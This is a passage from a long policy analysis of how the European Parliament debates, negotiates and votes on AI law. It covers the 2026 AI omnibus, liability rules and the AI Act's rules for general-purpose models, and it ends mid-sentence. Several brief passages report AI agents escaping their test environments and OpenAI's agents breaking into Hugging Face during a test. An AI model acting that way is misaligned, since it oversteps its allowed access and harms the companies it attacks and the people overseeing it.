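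In the week before a plenary session, the groups meet to settle whatever the specialists could not. A group's members from the same country form a national delegation. These delegations often meet first, and a large one can change the group's position or win permission to vote differently. Advisers then record the outcome in a voting list, which shows members whether to vote for, vote against or abstain on each item.

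Members depend on this list because plenary votes go by quickly. On 26 March they took 30 roll-call votes on the AI omnibus, along with many votes without a count, in about ten minutes, going by the times in HowTheyVote.eu's *Roll-Call Votes in the European Parliament* (2026). That leaves about twenty seconds per roll-call vote, which is too short to weigh an amendment on its merits. A campaigner who writes to all 720 members the evening before a vote is mostly too late, except with members who already doubt their group's line. The same effort would have more effect if it were directed at eight shadow rapporteurs and their advisers a couple of months earlier.

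A group cannot force its members to follow the list. It can withhold interesting files and speaking time, but the national party decides who gets a good place on the ballot at the next election, so members often side with the party when the two disagree. In the March vote on returning migrants, seven S&D members joined the right, six of them from Denmark and Malta. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French members of Renew and S&D largely abstained in the June vote on the AI omnibus, while their groups voted in favour. Across all groups, only 7 of the 73 French members who took part voted for the law, compared with 66 of 90 Germans. If a group's shadow rapporteur will not listen, an advocate may still be able to reach the group through a government or a national party.

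### The debate of 22 October 2026

In the October debate in Strasbourg, the political groups divided differently on each of three questions: whether the world needs common rules for AI, whether developers should pay for the damage their models cause, and whether more rules would hold Europe back.

Members from left and right wanted international rules, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, asked for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like arms control treaties. He would build it on the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary G7 commitments, but make it binding and bring in the United States and China. Michael McNamara of Renew, one of the Parliament's two rapporteurs on the AI omnibus, said Europe had to talk to people it disagreed with, including China. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of S&D,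 wanted a global forum of the main technological powers. Axel Voss of the EPP called for international inspections.

Several speakers compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons. The comparison emphasizes security, and politicians on both sides of the chamber are used to supporting arms control. An AI treaty would also bind American and Chinese developers, which answers the usual complaint that EU rules burden only companies doing business in Europe. Supporting a treaty was easy because the Parliament does not negotiate treaties and no speaker had to defend exact wording. Three weeks later, on 12 November, members adopted a non-binding resolution that called for, among other things, an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, The Brussels Times reports. On the five-stage scale, the argument was still a public mention, but it now came from the Parliament as a whole.

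Members divided much more clearly over liability. Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the AI liability directive a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes, and she saw no reason to treat an AI company differently. Centre-left and Green members also wanted to hold developers responsible for hacking attacks that use their models, according to a Politico report relayed by the Russian news site 72news.ru. Centre-right members opposed this and asked for less bureaucracy and more private investment. Commissioner Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that national governments had been reluctant and that no agreement had been in sight. He added that the AI Act and the revised law on defective products already cover part of the problem.

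The phone charger is a good comparison for people who already think of AI as a product, because it implies only that AI developers should get the treatment other manufacturers already get. But S&D and the Greens have 189 seats, and even if every member of Renew and The Left joined them, they would be 50 short of a majority of all members. They would need the EPP, whose speakers mostly put competitiveness first. They would also need the Commission to write a proposal, and Síkela did not offer one.

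Members of the EPP and ECR argued for fewer rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member and McNamara's co-rapporteur on the omnibus, accused Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" when they asked for more regulation while European developers fell behind. She said Europe could shape the world's rules only if it also led in developing the technology. Arkadiusz Mularczyk, a Polish member of ECR, made a similar point using a "blue card", which lets a member question another speaker. He asked Vigenin about Europe's lag behind the United States and China and whether strict rules deter investment. According to Fakti.bg, Vigenin replied that regulation does not hinder AI and that the lack of it in America was reducing public support for the technology.

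Both sides cited the summer's events. Lagodinsky answered Kokalari by pointing to the agents that had escaped their test environments. Alexandra Geese, another German Green, said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", a reference to Amodei's essay about pacing the frontier and to von der Leyen's use of it. So Geese accepted that advanced AI is dangerous but rejected von der Leyen's remedy. Agius Saliba made a similar objection to self-regulation.

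Soares quotes nobody from The Left, the Patriots or ESN, so the evidence for their positions comes from other occasions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports that in a debate in May, The Left joined the EPP, S&D and Renew in asking for a European strategy against dependence on foreign models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That argument appeals more widely than the one about liability, because socialists can take it as a warning about American corporations and conservatives can take it as a case for European industry.

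In March, the Patriots tried to write a version of it into law. They proposed that small and medium-sized companies could meet some of the AI Act's duties in a simpler way if they had trained their system, or the model underneath it, on computers in the EU. ECR asked for separate votes on the two halves. The lighter duties got 206 votes and the condition about EU computers got 112. ECR has 81 seats, so its members probably account for most of the difference. The groups to the right of the EPP united around competitiveness but divided over technological sovereignty once it burdened companies.

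ESN is harder to classify. Its amendments in March failed without a recorded count, and in June all 22 of its members who took part abstained.

### Two views inside the EPP

Voss and Kokalari belong to the same group but asked for very different things on the same morning. Voss, a German conservative, wanted an inspection regime like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what states do with nuclear material. Developers would have to test AI systems before selling them, report incidents and accept liability. These demands are close to those of people who worry about losing control of advanced AI. Kokalari attacked the members who wanted more regulation, but named only Greens and Socialists.

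Voss's and Kokalari's positions are partly compatible. Voss spoke about the world and Kokalari mainly about Europe, and a company in Stockholm loses no ground to its rivals if inspectors visit all of them. Still, a mandatory test before sale is a cost for European developers too, and the EPP speakers who opposed new liability rules would have to explain why they could accept such rules in an international agreement.

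Their work in the Parliament may explain part of the difference. Voss had been its rapporteur on the withdrawn liability directive, so he had spent years on who pays for damage. Kokalari had just negotiated a simplification law. Each was talking about a subject they knew, to people who had lobbied them on it.

A group can tolerate this in a debate, but in a vote its members need one instruction per item. The EPP had one on 16 June, when 167 of its 168 voting members supported the omnibus. Kokalari and McNamara had written the Parliament's position on that law. People who want tests and inspections have an ally in the EPP, which is the pivotal group, but he did not draft the position when the group last had to decide on AI. It is unknown whether he could persuade the group to support a binding text. That would depend heavily on which committee got the file and whom the EPP put in charge of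 it.

### Measuring agreement

Political scientists measure how united a group or a whole chamber is with an agreement index. Let M be the largest of the three counts in a vote (yes, no and abstain), and let T be their total. The index is:

(M − ½(T − M)) / T

The formula takes the share of members in the largest camp and subtracts half the share outside it. The result is 1 if everyone votes the same way, 0 if members divide equally between yes, no and abstention, and 0.25 if they split evenly between yes and no with no abstentions.

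On 26 March 2026 the Parliament adopted its position on the AI omnibus by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Of the 637 members counted, 68 were outside the largest camp, so the index is (569 − 68/2)/637, or about 0.84. The resolution of 12 November passed by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, so its index is (405 − 193/2)/598, or about 0.52.

The index varies with the text being voted on, and other votes do not fit a trend of growing division over AI during 2026. A resolution on AI in finance, which passed in November 2025 by 426 to 182 with 39 abstentions according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*, scores 0.49. A resolution on AI and trade scored 0.72 in May 2026, based on the totals in HowTheyVote.eu's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy*. The previous Parliament's final vote on the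 AI Act, in March 2024, scores 0.77.

The index can change between votes even on a single law. When the AI omnibus came back from the trilogue in June, the index was 0.47, little more than half the March figure. Only 68 members had voted against or abstained in March, so much of the right must have supported the Parliament's opening position even after losing its amendments. In June most of ECR, the Patriots and ESN abstained. The Patriots had also tried to block the text with a procedural motion, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

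HowTheyVote.eu's count for 16 June makes it possible to calculate the index for each group.

| Group | Yes | No | Abstain | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESN | 0 | 0 | 22 | 1.00 |
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 | 0.83 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 | 0.76 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 | 0.74 |
| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 | 0.64 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 | 0.63 |
| PfE | 20 | 6 | 51 | 0.49 |
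| Non-attached | 9 | 14 | 5 | 0.25 |

The non-attached members have no common line to follow, so their 0.25 shows roughly how united members are without a group. The Patriots were the least united of the actual groups, with members in all three camps. The index measures unity rather than support, so ESN's perfect score means only that its members all voted the same way. The EPP's 0.99 matters most in practice, because a pivotal group that votes as a bloc is a reliable partner, and whoever wrote its line that day delivered 167 votes.

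### The limits of roll-call votes

Groups decide which votes are recorded by name. The final vote on a law always is, but most amendments get a roll call only if somebody asks for one. On 26 March, ECR requested roll calls on 19 amendments or parts of amendments, The Left on six and the Patriots on four, while members adopted dozens of committee amendments in one block without a count. Groups request roll calls partly to show their own members' loyalty or to embarrass others. A researcher who worked only from roll calls would therefore see many of the disputes ECR wanted to publicise but few of the points on which everybody had quietly agreed.

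Members can also vote the same way for different reasons. A member who voted for the omnibus in June may have cared about the delays or about the ban on "nudification" apps. The Left mostly voted no and ESN abstained, possibly because The Left thought the law removed too many rules and ESN thought it removed too few. The November resolution is just as hard to interpret because it covered subjects from nuclear-style agreements to electoral law. The Brussels Times gives only the totals, which don't show which groups cast the 133 votes against the resolution, let alone whether those votes reflected an opinion about advanced AI.

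Agreement can also be high because negotiators who expected opposition removed the contested sentence before the vote. The weaker text then passes with a large majority, and the index rises although nobody has changed their mind. An argument that a shadow rapporteur traded away in committee never appears in a plenary roll call.

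## How committees and lead negotiators select arguments

Axel Voss and Arba Kokalari, the two EPP members who disagreed about AI in October, did their best-known work on it in different committees, Voss in legal affairs and Kokalari in internal market. When a committee gets a proposal, its members decide which of the hundreds or thousands of suggested changes to keep, and its rapporteur later decides what to defend in the trilogue. Most arguments have already succeeded or failed by the time the political groups tell their members how to vote in plenary.

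### Why the venue matters

Political scientists call the body that decides a question its venue. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), used the concept to explain how nuclear power lost its political protection in the United States. For years, one congressional committee and one agency, both supportive of nuclear power, made most of the decisions, and discussion centered on progress and cheap electricity. Opponents then took their case to the courts, state regulators and other committees, where safety and cost mattered more. Virginie Guiraudon described a European example in *European Integration and Migration Policy* (2000). Interior ministry officials who kept losing to judges and other ministries at home moved migration control into meetings between governments at European level, where the judges and other ministries were not represented.

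A parliamentary committee's remit, its specialist staff and the outside groups it hears regularly all influence which reasons its members treat as relevant. In a committee on industry, a company hardly has to explain why the cost of testing matters. Members of a committee on civil liberties will want to know what happens to the people whom an untested system misjudges. Members also choose committees that suit their interests, so some of the apparent effect of the remit may come from who joined. The research behind these points is not about AI or the European Parliament, but committees have fought over a law for seven months, which suggests that they think the choice of committee matters.

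### How a proposal gets to a committee

Parliament's president refers each proposal to the committee whose remit fits it. The European Parliament's (2025) Rules of Procedure list 22 standing committees, none of them for AI, so a law on AI tends to fall within the remits of several.

Since July 2024 the president has been able to put up to three committees in charge, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Under the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024), a committee or political group that disagrees has two weeks to challenge the choice and must propose an alternative in writing. The Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's president and the leaders of the political groups, can ask the committee chairs for a recommendation before it decides. The legal question of which committee is competent can easily turn into a bargain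 over posts, because each group leader knows which committees the group chairs and which rapporteurs it can hope to appoint.

A committee's role in a file determines how much its members can do for an argument. Committees that lead jointly write one report and vote on it together. A committee that only gives an opinion can suggest amendments, which the lead committee can reject. Until 2024, an "associated" committee had an intermediate role and could have exclusive competence over particular articles. Under an older version of the Parliament's rules (European Parliament, 2013), the lead committee had to accept its amendments to those articles without a vote. A specialist committee could therefore in effect write one article of a law that another committee controlled.

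The current rules no longer list that arrangement. A committee that wants more than an opinion now has to win joint leadership, so the first referral matters more. When more than three committees claim a file, Parliament can set up a temporary committee. Agence Europe's *MEPs suggest setting up temporary committees* described this option in March 2024 as a last resort.

### Seven months without a rapporteur

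When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Parliament gave the lead to the internal market committee alone. Several other committees objected, and a solution proposed in October seemed only to revive the dispute, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021). Table.Media reported that the group leaders settled it on 1 December, after seven months, by splitting the lead between the internal market and civil liberties committees. Three more committees got smaller shares, which the law firm Taylor Wessing lists in *KI-VO* (2023). The table's last column is inferred from the committees' remits, and counting their amendments might correct it.

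| Committee | Share in the AI Act | Arguments its remit favours |
|---|---|---|
| Internal market and consumer protection | Joint lead | Product safety; equal rules for sellers across the EU |
| Civil liberties, justice and home affairs | Joint lead | Fundamental rights, above all in policing and surveillance |
| Legal affairs | Exclusive competence over information for users, human oversight, transparency of systems such as chatbots, and codes of conduct | Liability; legal certainty |
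| Industry, research and energy | Exclusive competence over accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and over support for small firms and start-ups | Competitiveness; cybersecurity |
| Culture and education | A part in classifying high-risk systems | Effects on schools, media and artists |

The decision to have the internal market and civil liberties committees share the lead helped people who wanted to restrict police use of facial recognition. If the internal market committee had kept the sole lead, their natural allies in the civil liberties committee might have had to submit their amendments as an opinion. Instead, those allies voted on the whole text and supplied one of the two rapporteurs. Parliament's position of June 2023 included a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The joint lead was probably not the only reason, because a majority of Parliament had already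 asked for such a ban in a non-binding resolution in October 2021.

No committee was clearly responsible for arguments about loss of control. The most relevant articles were those on human oversight, which belonged to legal affairs, and on robustness and cybersecurity, which belonged to industry. The Commission had written both for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Someone who worried about much more capable models had to persuade a committee to extend its article to systems that resist supervision, or convince the lead rapporteurs that the law needed new provisions.

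The split also distributed influence among the political groups. The lead rapporteurs were Brando Benifei of S&D and Dragoș Tudorache of Renew. The EPP had neither post, but two of its members, Voss and Eva Maydell, wrote the contributions of the legal affairs and industry committees, which had exclusive competence over certain articles. A trade association that found the lead rapporteurs unsympathetic could therefore take its arguments about cybersecurity or start-ups to Maydell, and the lead committees would have to accept whatever her committee adopted on those articles.

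The committees disagreed again when the Commission proposed the AI omnibus in November 2025. *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 17 December that Parliament had needed only about four weeks to confirm the same two committees as joint leads. The new two-week deadline for challenges and the precedent may have helped. The groups then still had to appoint rapporteurs, and Bertuzzi expected no substantive work before late January. The two committees adopted their joint position in March by 101 votes to 9, according to InfoCom.

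### From draft report to negotiating mandate

A rapporteur's work can begin before there is a proposal. The 2024 rules encourage committees to consider appointing one to follow the preparations for any law in the Commission's work programme. An advocate who identifies this person can reach the future negotiator while Commission officials are still drafting.

Once the Commission's proposal arrives, the rapporteur writes a draft report with changes to it. On a file with two lead committees, the rapporteurs write the draft together, so each needs the other's agreement. The draft largely determines what other members discuss. If the rapporteur leaves a point out, someone else has to propose it and find a majority, whereas opponents have to remove a point that is already in the draft.

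Other members then table amendments, often with wording from companies or campaigners. On 30 June 2022 the two lead committees debated some 3,000 amendments to the AI Act. Agence Europe reported that Benifei told his colleagues the number reflected the law's importance. It also reflects how easy it is to get an amendment tabled, since one sympathetic member is enough. An argument can therefore reach the third stage of a hearing, draft legal wording, and still be competing with thousands of other amendments.

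Voting separately on 3,000 amendments would take almost 17 hours at twenty seconds each, roughly the pace of the plenary votes on the AI omnibus, and would produce an incoherent law. So the rapporteur sorts the amendments by article, drafts a compromise text for each article, and negotiates it with the shadow rapporteurs. Their advisers usually meet first to settle what they can, and leave the political disputes to the members. If the committee adopts a compromise, the individual amendments to that passage fall without a vote.

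The rapporteur has a good deal of control, because he or she writes the first version of each compromise and decides when the negotiators discuss it. The rapporteur can also link compromises, for example by offering the EPP lighter duties for small firms in return for supporting a ban that the Greens want, and can choose which groups to build a majority with. But a rapporteur who ignores the largest groups risks losing the vote in committee or in plenary, so a shadow rapporteur from a pivotal group has nearly as much influence on some articles.

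The committees voted on the resulting AI Act text in May 2023, more than ten months after debating the amendments. A committee's report normally becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate unless enough members demand a plenary vote. In this case, the plenary voted on the text itself in June, and the rapporteurs took that version into the trilogue.

An advocate can usually influence a law more through a single compromise meeting than through a speech in plenary. Suppose the shadow rapporteurs are discussing a duty to report serious incidents, and the EPP's adviser objects that companies would have to report every software fault. If a researcher has given the S&D's adviser a definition that covers only faults that cause injury or let a system act outside its limits, that adviser can propose it there, and it may be in the law two years later. A member who makes the same point in plenary has only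 a minute or two to speak, and the voting lists are already finished by then.

The negotiators hold these meetings in private, so outsiders mostly learn about them from participants, who have reason to exaggerate their own role. Speeches can still put pressure on the Commission. In the October debate, members who wanted liability rules could do little except make speeches, because there was no proposal to negotiate.

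### The AI Liability Directive

There had been a proposal for almost three years. It had a committed rapporteur from the largest group, and it failed anyway.

The idea of an AI liability law came from Parliament. In a 2017 resolution on robotics, members noted that ordinary liability law was poorly suited to machines that learn from their own experience (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In October 2020, they used a text drafted by Voss to formally ask the Commission for a law. They wanted strict liability for high-risk systems, meaning the operator pays for damage even if it did nothing wrong, and compulsory insurance.

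Industry tried to limit the proposal before it appeared. In August 2022, nine trade associations wrote to the Commission that new liability rules should exclude non-material damage and should not shift the burden of proof for all AI applications (CCIA Europe, *9 Associations Call for Balanced Liability Rules for Consumers and Businesses*, 2022). CCIA Europe, one of the nine, represents large technology companies.

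The proposal of 28 September 2022 was milder than Parliament's request. It still required the victim to show fault, but made that easier in two ways. If a job applicant believed that recruitment software had rejected her unlawfully, a court could order the company to disclose evidence about the system, because the AI Act treats such software as high-risk. If she then showed that the company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, and that the breach had probably influenced the software's output, the court would presume that it had, though the company could try to rebut this. She would still have to prove that the output had caused her loss. The Commission left the question of strict liability to a later review.

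This was closer to what the nine associations wanted than to what Parliament had asked for. Their letter is weak evidence of influence, though, because it arrived about a month before publication, when officials must have finished most of the text. The same companies may well have made the same case earlier.

In Parliament, the legal affairs committee led on the directive, with Voss as rapporteur, but it did little for a long time while the institutions negotiated the AI Act and a revised law on defective products. The internal market committee was to give an opinion, and its rapporteur, the Polish ECR member Kosma Złotowski, rejected the whole text. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it meant to withdraw the proposal, which Voss wanted to save. Złotowski welcomed the decision at a meeting of the internal market committee, where right and left clashed over whether the law was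 needed, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*.

The committees' remits may explain part of this. Lawyers who work on compensation notice victims who can't prove their cases. Members who work on the internal market had just finished the AI Act and could see the directive as a second set of duties for the same companies. But Złotowski's political group opposes much EU regulation in any committee, so his politics probably mattered more than his committee.

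The Commission formally withdrew the directive in the second half of 2025. Soares reports that in the October debate Commissioner Síkela blamed the Council's reluctance and the lack of an agreement, and said the Commission had supported the directive. This is plausible but hard to check, because the Council never adopted a position that would show which governments were opposed. Parliament had not adopted a position either, so the two had not reached an agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law. Both could have played a part, since the Council's reluctance may have given the Commission an acceptable reason for a withdrawal it had come to want anyway.

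Supporters soon looked for new examples. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (January 2026), Lagodinsky and Vogelezang wrote about chatbots that imitate a personal relationship. Their main example was Adam Raine, a 17-year-old American who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents are suing OpenAI. Lagodinsky and Vogelezang argued that a family in Europe would find it almost impossible to prove its case.

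By September the example had changed again. Voss, Benifei, McNamara and van Sparrentak called for an AI Liability Act that would let people and businesses claim compensation from AI providers, even for damage nobody had foreseen. Vietnam's state news agency, in a report on Báo Mới, linked the campaign to the year's AI cyberattacks. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports much the same from supporters. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the incidents had exposed gaps in the law, which left European businesses without full protection when big companies run experiments that cause harm.

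Opponents reply that the EU already has enough law. Virkkunen said in Dublin in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with autonomous agents, Jahangir reports, and Kokalari pointed out that parts of the Act are not yet in force. The EU also has a revised directive on defective products, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and does not require victims to prove that the maker was at fault.

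The AI Act is the weaker of these answers. It lets authorities fine a provider, but the money does not go to the victim, as Benifei told Jahangir. The directive on defective products does provide compensation, and it may do more for a consumer injured by a faulty AI product than the abandoned proposal would have. But it compensates only private individuals, and it applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into use. Hugging Face shows both gaps, because it is a company and OpenAI's agents broke into it during a test. The campaign is therefore strongest where it asks narrowly for rules that cover businesses as victims and harm during development. Van Sparrentak wants the new act to cover testing and development, and Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

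The four campaigners belong to the EPP, S&D, Renew and the Greens. The last three groups together are far short of a majority, so Voss, who belongs to the EPP, is the campaign's most valuable member. He has so far been unable to persuade his group to support the campaign.

### Resolutions that bind nobody

Parliament did much of its early thinking about AI in own-initiative reports, which need no Commission proposal. In early 2020 the EPP, S&D and Renew agreed to set up several special committees and share out the chairs. According to Petitjean and Fontana's *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, S&D wanted the committee Renew would chair to deal only with AI, while Renew wanted it to cover digital policy more widely. The committee, which could not amend laws, was named "Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age" and worked until 2022, with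 Tudorache as chair and Voss as rapporteur.

In his draft report of November 2021, Voss warned that the EU could become a "digital colony" of China, the United States and other states, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. The AI Act still had no agreed lead committee. When the group leaders settled that dispute three weeks later, Tudorache became one of the two lead rapporteurs and Voss wrote the legal affairs committee's contribution. The special committee probably had more effect through the two men's experience and contacts than through its report.

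The most ambitious recent example is a draft report of 25 March 2026 from the constitutional affairs committee, which deals with the EU's treaties and institutions. Its rapporteur, Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek member of the EPP, compared AI to nuclear technology in the mid-twentieth century and asked for a dedicated international treaty. He cannot have got the idea from the incidents, since the report came well before the July break-in at Hugging Face, but they may have made it easier for others to accept.

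By October the committee had adopted a version that asked for an agreement similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaties. It also proposed a principle of responsibility for harm caused by AI in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as the Bulgarian outlet Taralej reports. The plenary kept the request for an agreement in its resolution of 12 November, applied it to technologies with global implications for security and society, and wanted the EU to take a leading role. According to The Brussels Times, members also wanted:

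- new Charter rights to algorithmic transparency and to protection of a person's identity and likeness;
- priority for European AI tools, and "strategic autonomy" in every part of the AI industry;
- an AI observatory inside Parliament, at no extra cost;
- a reform of European electoral law;
- human responsibility for every political decision.

The newspaper does not mention the liability principle. Members may have dropped it, or the summary may simply be too short to include it.

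Drafters of a binding text would have to solve a problem with the treaty model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits the others never to acquire them. Applied literally to the most capable AI models, it would protect the lead of the United States and China and forbid Europe to catch up, yet the resolution also demands European autonomy in AI. Members may have had only the inspections and shared restraint in mind. According to Calea Europeană's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale*, they added that safeguards should not unduly slow innovation or harm competitiveness. This made the text easier to support for members who share Kokalari's worries, and nobody had to say what would happen if safety and competitiveness conflicted.

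Parliament seems to find it easier to make bold demands in non-binding resolutions, because no company has to comply with them and no government has to pay. It asked for strict liability in 2020, when it did not need the Council's agreement, and the Commission's proposal two years later left it out. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports that in March 2026 members also called for a permanent solution to the use of copyrighted works in AI training.

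The ban on live facial recognition did go from a resolution into Parliament's binding position, though governments won exceptions for the police in the trilogue. Non-binding texts don't always attract wide support either. The November resolution got far fewer votes than Parliament's opening position on the AI omnibus, which had direct legal consequences. The members who voted against the resolution presumably thought its wording might matter later.

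It can matter most if members formally request a law, as they did on liability in 2020. Such a request needs a majority of all members, and the Commission then has three months to say what it will do. If the Commission is late, Parliament can invite it to explain itself in plenary. The Commission can still refuse the request. But the four members who want an AI Liability Act could use this procedure, without the Commission's permission, to find out whether the EPP would follow Voss.

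## How rules for general-purpose AI entered the AI Act, 2021 to 2023

Voss has not yet persuaded his group on liability, but another argument he made early became law. In 2022 he suggested in the legal affairs committee that the AI Act should cover general-purpose AI, which the Commission had left out of its proposal. In December 2023 negotiators agreed that developers of the most capable models would have their own duties, however people use the models.

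People who made this argument wanted developers to carry duties themselves, rather than leave everything to the companies that build products on their models. They wanted those duties to apply whatever the product is for, and some wanted heavier duties for the most capable models. Governments accepted some duties for developers in 2022, but heavier duties for the most capable models entered the negotiations only in autumn 2023.

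### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its intended purpose. Software for ranking job applicants was high-risk, so its provider would have to test and document it. A language model that could rank applicants, translate contracts or write advertisements had no single purpose, and the proposal had no category for it. According to Council minutes cited in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), the Commission at first saw no need to define such systems, "as only high-risk use is regulated".

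That position is natural in product-safety law, which puts most of the responsibility on whoever sells the finished product. It works less well when the seller cannot inspect the main component. A small company that built a recruitment tool on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen.

In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council turned the omission into an explicit exemption. Its first compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added Article 52a, under which placing a general-purpose system on the market would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The exemption covered both open-source and commercial systems, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

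The exemption probably also helped its opponents, because it put general-purpose AI in a specific article that they could respond to. Governments commented on Article 52a, and several parliamentary committees proposed amending it or suggested rules of their own.

### Duties for developers, 2022

The Future of Life Institute, where Risto Uuk works, proposed one of the most detailed alternatives. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) contained fully drafted articles for the Act. Under these, developers would have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and the other high-risk requirements as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and keep checking for new risks. An independent body would examine each system before it went on sale.

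The institute campaigns on severe risks, but it based its argument mostly on product safety and competitiveness. It wrote that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products, and that small European companies would be responsible for systems built by large American or Chinese firms. It gave examples of bias, extremist content and leaked personal data. It also noted that Voss had already included a version of its main recommendation in his draft opinion.

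The same month, the French presidency deleted the Slovenian exemption. The presidency's new Articles 4a to 4c placed some duties on developers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) shows. National experts discussed the text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. According to minutes that Schyns cites, some governments welcomed the change and others wanted no rules for these systems. The Commission now supported including these systems in the Act.

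Large American developers opposed the French approach. According to Schyns, Google told the Commission that this approach "completely shifts the burden" to the developers of general-purpose systems, and wrote in July that they would find some of the requirements difficult or impossible to meet. Google wanted the company that adapts a model to a high-risk task to be responsible for complying. Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency, which followed the French one, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI.

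Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on the official record of that meeting and on a white paper that OpenAI sent in September. The company worried that the Act would treat all its systems as high-risk by default. It described its safety measures at length and argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways.

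The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Some of the requirements for high-risk AI would apply to general-purpose systems that could end up in high-risk products, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and written an implementing act, a type of secondary law that national experts oversee. The Council's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) says the implementing act would take account of technical feasibility and market developments. Developers would still have duties in principle, but these were left undefined and still depended on how others might use the system.

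### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Member states' ambassadors had approved the Council's text twelve days earlier, and ministers adopted it six days after the release. Parliament still had about 3,000 amendments to sort, so it could respond to ChatGPT in its opening position, while the Council would have to revise its mandate later.

ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard, as Chun and colleagues put it, but Parliament did not change course at once. About twelve weeks after the release, Corporate Europe Observatory, which published Schyns's work and followed the negotiations closely, thought its side was losing. It wrote in February 2023 that both Parliament and the Council had postponed the question of general-purpose AI, and it blamed lobbying by the big technology companies.

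The pressure grew in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, and Italy's data-protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The order, issued on 31 March, took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. Many voters were now using a product without a fixed purpose, so Members of Parliament no longer had to imagine one. This familiarity may have mattered more than any new evidence of danger, since the problems that campaigners described in 2023, such as bias and false information, were largely the ones they had described the year before.

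### The letters of spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Well over a thousand people signed it early on, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter was not about the AI Act, and its argument was much more alarming than the one in the institute's 2022 paper.

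Three weeks later the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, published a brief on the Act signed by about fifty experts. The signatories wanted general-purpose AI covered throughout its development, and they objected to letting developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Many of them distrusted talk of future superintelligence and cared more about discrimination, data and the power of a few companies. The two groups disagreed openly about which risks mattered, but both gave lawmakers a reason to regulate models directly.

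Twelve members of Parliament who were working on the Act, including Benifei and Tudorache, replied to the pause letter in a public statement on 17 April. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its central message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules in the AI Act specifically for foundation models, the usual name at the time for general-purpose models. They also asked von der Leyen and President Biden to call a world summit on AI.

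The statement is unusually direct evidence that lawmakers had noticed an outside argument, since its signatories named the letter they were answering. It is weaker evidence that the letter changed the law. The lawmakers did not take up the letter's proposed six-month pause, and they had been discussing general-purpose AI for months. The well-known letter may have just helped them defend a plan they already had.

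Open-source developers also wrote letters. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, warned Parliament in late April that heavy duties on open models would strengthen the largest companies. By the committee vote on 11 May, Parliament had heard from people who wanted strict rules for every model, people who feared for open research, and companies that wanted the rules to apply to how AI is used.

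### Parliament's text of June 2023

Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* describes "long months of internal negotiations" before the committee vote. In plenary on 14 June, 499 members voted for the text, 28 voted against and 93 abstained. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) calls Parliament's text the only draft of the Act with detailed rules on foundation models.

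Those rules were in a new Article 28b. Before releasing a foundation model, its developer would have to:

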